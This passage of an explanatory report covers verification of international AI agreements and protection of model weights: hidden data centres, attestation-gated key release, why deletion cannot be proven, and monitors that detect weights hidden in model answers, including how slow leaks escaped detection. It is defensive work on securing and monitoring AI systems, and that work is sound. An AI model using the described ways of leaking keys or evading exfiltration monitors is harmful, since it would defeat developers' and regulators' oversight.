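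Secrecy is a more serious objection, because recomputing an answer requires the model's weights and the customer's prompt. No company wants to show these to a government inspector, let alone a foreign one. Cankaya would keep the weights and prompts in a sealed facility in the operator's building, with at least three separate computers, trusted by the operator, the inspector and a third party. The computers would repeat the same work and release a short verdict only if they agreed. Cankaya acknowledges that even a leak of a few bits could matter. Some of a company's most valuable secrets, such as an improvement to its training method, may fit into a few sentences. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that research and policy work now could reduce the costs and security concerns before states try to negotiate an agreement.

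None of these measures reveals a second data centre that the operator never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for such sites through inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images, including infrared ones. Inspectors could also check the plans of declared buildings for hidden rooms. But the report says a well-hidden site, for example one under water, would be hard to find with these methods, as would training spread over many small sites. Clymer notes intelligence agencies' estimates of secret weapons stocks have had a median error of around 15%. Chips may be easier to count, but Clymer still thinks a state might be able to hide 5% of them.

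An error of 5% might be tolerable for a ban on frontier training, although the declared servers could still generate training data for a hidden site. It is far too large for a ban on fine-tuning. In the example, 5% is 51 GPUs, which could train on about 4 billion tokens a day in a building the inspector has never visited. To fine-tune the approved model, the company would first need a copy of its weights in that building.

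## Releasing encrypted weights only to approved machines

Anyone who can read a model's weights can copy them, and the copying leaves no trace in the receipts.

Four conditions must all hold to prevent an operator from copying the weights it serves: the operator has never had a readable copy, nobody else gives it one, the chip keeps the weights secret while the model runs, and the software that reads them cannot send them out. A receipt is not evidence for any of these conditions. It identifies the weights that the server loaded, but not where the files came from or who else can read them. Even an attestation quote for flawless server software covers only the copy inside that TEE, and the server may have loaded that copy from readable files on disk.

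Key release is meant to keep the operator from ever having a readable copy of the weights. The developer gives the operator only encrypted weights, and the key goes directly to a TEE whose measurement the developer has approved.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design built around a key service, a program that stores keys and decides who gets them:

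1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to the key service, with a policy that lists the measurements allowed to receive it.
2. The operator stores the encrypted file and starts the model server in a TEE.
3. The server generates a fresh pair of keys and obtains a quote that contains the public one.
4. The key service verifies the quote and compares its measurement with the policy.
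5. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the quote and sends it back.
6. The server decrypts first the key and then the weights, both inside the TEE.

The TEE has no connection of its own to the outside, so all these messages pass through the operator's programs. The operator can save the reply in the fifth step:

`reply = Encrypt(public key from the quote, key to the weights)`

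But only the private key inside the TEE can open it, so the saved reply is useless to the operator.

The policy has to cover the program that reads the weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which a program with different code, or the same code with different start-up options, gets the encrypted file but not the key. This took extra work because the company's quotes cover a whole virtual machine, which runs several programs. With the launch measurement alone, any of these programs could have requested another's key.

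Security also depends on who runs the key service. Running it in the developer's account with the cloud company that hosts the model is most convenient, but anyone who takes over an administrator's account there can find the encrypted weights and edit the policy to decrypt them. The cloud company could also bypass the policy. Running the key service on the developer's own machine avoids these risks, but the developer then has to secure the connection and write code that validates quotes correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected hardware. A RAND report they cite effectively requires this for models that need protection from state-sponsored attackers.

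In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider puts the keys and the policy into a key service that runs on local premises ("on-prem"). If the operator administers that service, the operator can approve its own software, and the check no longer restrains it.

The policy must also be kept up to date. If it still accepts an old version of the server with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version, let it receive the key and then exploit the flaw. After a breach like NEAR AI's, the developer of a secret model would have to remove the vulnerable version's measurement from the policy immediately. Removing it wouldn't protect the weights on a server that already had the key, because an intruder who can run code in the model server can read the weights it is using. A policy that accepted developer images, like those Miller found at Phala, would release the key to a machine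 where the operator can log in.

Besides insecure backups, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does not cover training, fine-tuning, research on the model's internals, or the security of connections between GPUs. Training is a large omission because a developer who trains a model on ordinary servers has readable weights there before encrypting them.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for release policies. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), there is demand for it because customers want to run valuable models on infrastructure they control, but once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract.

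In the Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes a manifest that identifies the weights and contains a policy signed by the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service. The policy lists the measurements of approved model servers and the evidence the hardware must supply, which may include a report from the GPU. The manifest can also link to a separate signature showing who published the weights.

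The exchange is much the same as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, but adds a single-use nonce. The key service must also know beforehand which manifest applies. Otherwise an operator could write a manifest that approves its own software, sign it with its own keys and present a policy whose signatures are all valid.

Siddique demonstrates the decision with two requests under the same manifest. The key service releases the key to the server that reports the approved measurement. It refuses the other server, which reports a measurement that stands for modified software and isn't on the list. The size of the modification doesn't matter. The key service can't distinguish a harmless update from a program that sends the weights to the operator, so it refuses both until the builder and the custodian approve the new measurement.

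The software in this demonstration constructed synthetic evidence and used a placeholder key, with no real chip involved. Pogorelec reports that the public demo runs the key service and the model server in one ordinary Python process. The 91 test cases that OPAQUE published also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's report. Passing them shows that the decision logic works as written, but not that any hardware keeps the weights secret. OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. A developer would still have to test the specific machines where it planned to install its model.

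Authorization under the manifest expires, so the server has to renew it at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the server must stop serving the model and wipe the key from its memory. This would let a developer cut off a customer who breaks the contract, or retire a server version with a newly discovered flaw. But the server needs a reliable clock, which many TEEs lack. Siddique also cautions that Python code alone can't establish that the key is gone from memory. And expiry doesn't affect any copy of the weights that somebody has already exported.

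Stolen hardware keys do more damage here than with receipts. An operator who has one could forge a single quote, receive the decryption key for the weights on a laptop, and keep a permanent copy of the model.

### A hospital, a developer and a former host

Siddique describes the manifest as protecting the model from the customer, but a regulator may be more worried about the developer. Whether key release can support a claim that the model has not been copied depends on what the operator has already had access to.

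Suppose a hospital runs a developer's secret model on its own servers and has only ever received the encrypted file. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the operator of such a platform a limited role. The other parties rely on it to start the machines correctly and keep them running, but don't trust it with readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory. Key release can support the claim that this hospital has no readable copy, on three conditions:

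- The hardware is sound, so nobody has read the protected memory or extracted an attestation key.
- The measured code has no export path. An approved program with a function for exporting weights still has that function, as the Agentic AI Foundation article notes.
- Nobody has leaked the weights upstream, for instance from the developer's training servers. The hospital could otherwise have a copy that never passed through its TEE.

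Of the three, the code is the one an inspector can examine best. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the source and reproduce the build. They also recommend logging every use of the key service and, for especially risky models, suggest keeping the service offline until a server needs the key.

Such a log would show the inspector which TEEs received the key. The developer keeps the log and has a reason to keep it accurate, since the developer would lose the most if the hospital got a copy of the weights. But if the developer and the hospital were secretly cooperating, the developer could just hand over the weights.

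The hospital can also keep the encrypted file indefinitely. If someone breaks into the key service in five years, or finds a way to break the encryption, that file becomes a readable copy of the weights. The claim therefore covers only the time up to the inspection.

Key release provides much weaker evidence about the company that promised a regulator it would stop training, because that company serves its own model. It had the weights before anyone encrypted them, and it can read them from its own training servers without an attestation quote. It may also control the release policy, which would let it approve any measurement it liked. Key release can protect the company's weights from thieves and from its cloud provider, but it gives the regulator no evidence about the company's own copies.

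Suppose a hosting company served the model from ordinary disks for a year before switching to key release. After the switch, its evidence is as good as the hospital's, with the same kind of TEE, valid quotes, and a complete log from the key service. But the weight files from that year may still be on a backup tape, which this evidence doesn't cover. The switch helps only with later models that the company receives solely in encrypted form.

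Anyone can download a readable copy of open weights, so every host of an open-weight model is in this position. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists irreversible spread among the reasons such models are hard to control. A service that runs gpt-oss-120b in a TEE can protect its customers' prompts, but protecting the weights would be pointless.

### Why a signature can't prove deletion

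The hosting company could offer to delete its old files and have a TEE sign a record of the deletion. Even a true record wouldn't prove that no copies remain. If somebody copied a disk at eleven and the TEE overwrote it at noon, the TEE would sign the same statement as if the disk had never been copied. Copying leaves no mark on the original that a machine could later use to count the copies. The inspector would have to know every place the files might have gone to conclude that none remain.

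Amodo Design's memory wipe is better evidence for a single machine, because it shows that the machine's memory is full of other data. It doesn't cover a disk that isn't connected to the machine.

Destroying a key can be more convincing than destroying files. If the weights have existed outside TEEs only in encrypted form, and the key has never left a TEE, wiping the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, wherever it is. But the inspector needs evidence about the whole history of the weights and the key, because a readable copy made at any time before the wipe would survive it.

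Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline two ways for a developer to limit its own access to the weights. The developer can train on well-guarded ordinary servers and destroy the readable weights as soon as it has encrypted them. This leaves thieves less to steal, but a regulator has to trust that the weights were destroyed. Alternatively, the developer can train and finish the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there, so that it never has a readable copy. If the hardware is sound, the code has been reviewed and the key service is outside the developer's control, the developer would be in much the same position as the hospital.

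This would be hard to do for the largest models, since *AViD Workshop 2026* considered current confidential computing typically unsuitable for weights of several terabytes. It would also have to cover training from the beginning, because a developer that only fine-tuned its model in a TEE would still have a readable copy of the original weights, which may be nearly as good.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

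A server with no function for exporting the weights still has to send out answers, and an intruder who controls the server could hide small pieces of the weights in the wording of those answers.

The simplest defence against weight theft is to limit how much data leaves the building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB gets out, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a defender can set a strict limit and still let customers receive their answers.

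A developer can also check the model's answers for hidden data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose logging every prompt and answer together with the random seed. A separate, trusted server then recomputes a random sample and flags words that the model would be very unlikely to produce if run correctly. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the check.

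Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tamper with the checking server or the logs, can't predict which answers will be checked, and has no side channel. They also stress that their method detects leaks but doesn't prevent them. It can slow the attacker down long enough for the developer to respond or for the stolen model to go out of date.

Rounding on GPUs makes honest servers produce mismatches too. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore combines evidence from many answers. Its monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and rises when answers deviate more often than rounding explains. An alarm sounds if the score reaches 200. On honest traffic, the score isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in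 measuring how often honest answers deviate brings the maximum chance of a false alarm to 1%. This limit holds only while the software and the mix of prompts stay as they were during that measurement.

In tests on four models, the monitor caught every simulated leak by an attacker who couldn't see the server's random choices. The median time to an alarm was 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. Better-informed attackers who leaked more slowly sometimes escaped detection for all 250 answers of a test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested an alarm that went off at the first word in the most suspicious class of Rinberg and colleagues' classification. It went off on nearly every honest series of answers and missed the simpler attack entirely. This is a weakness of the alarm rule more than of the recomputation, because Rinberg and colleagues had left it to each service to decide how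 to combine the results for single words.

These methods help a developer guard against a compromised server. They don't restrain a developer that wants to copy its own files.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a leak too slow to carry a whole model could still carry a small secret. The decryption key released to an approved machine is such a secret. An operator that already stores the encrypted weights needs only this key to read them, and because the key is usually 16 or 32 bytes long, a limit of gigabytes on outgoing data would not stop it from leaking. The model server could reduce this risk by erasing the key from memory as soon as it had decrypted the weights, and a reviewer would have to check that the measured code does so.
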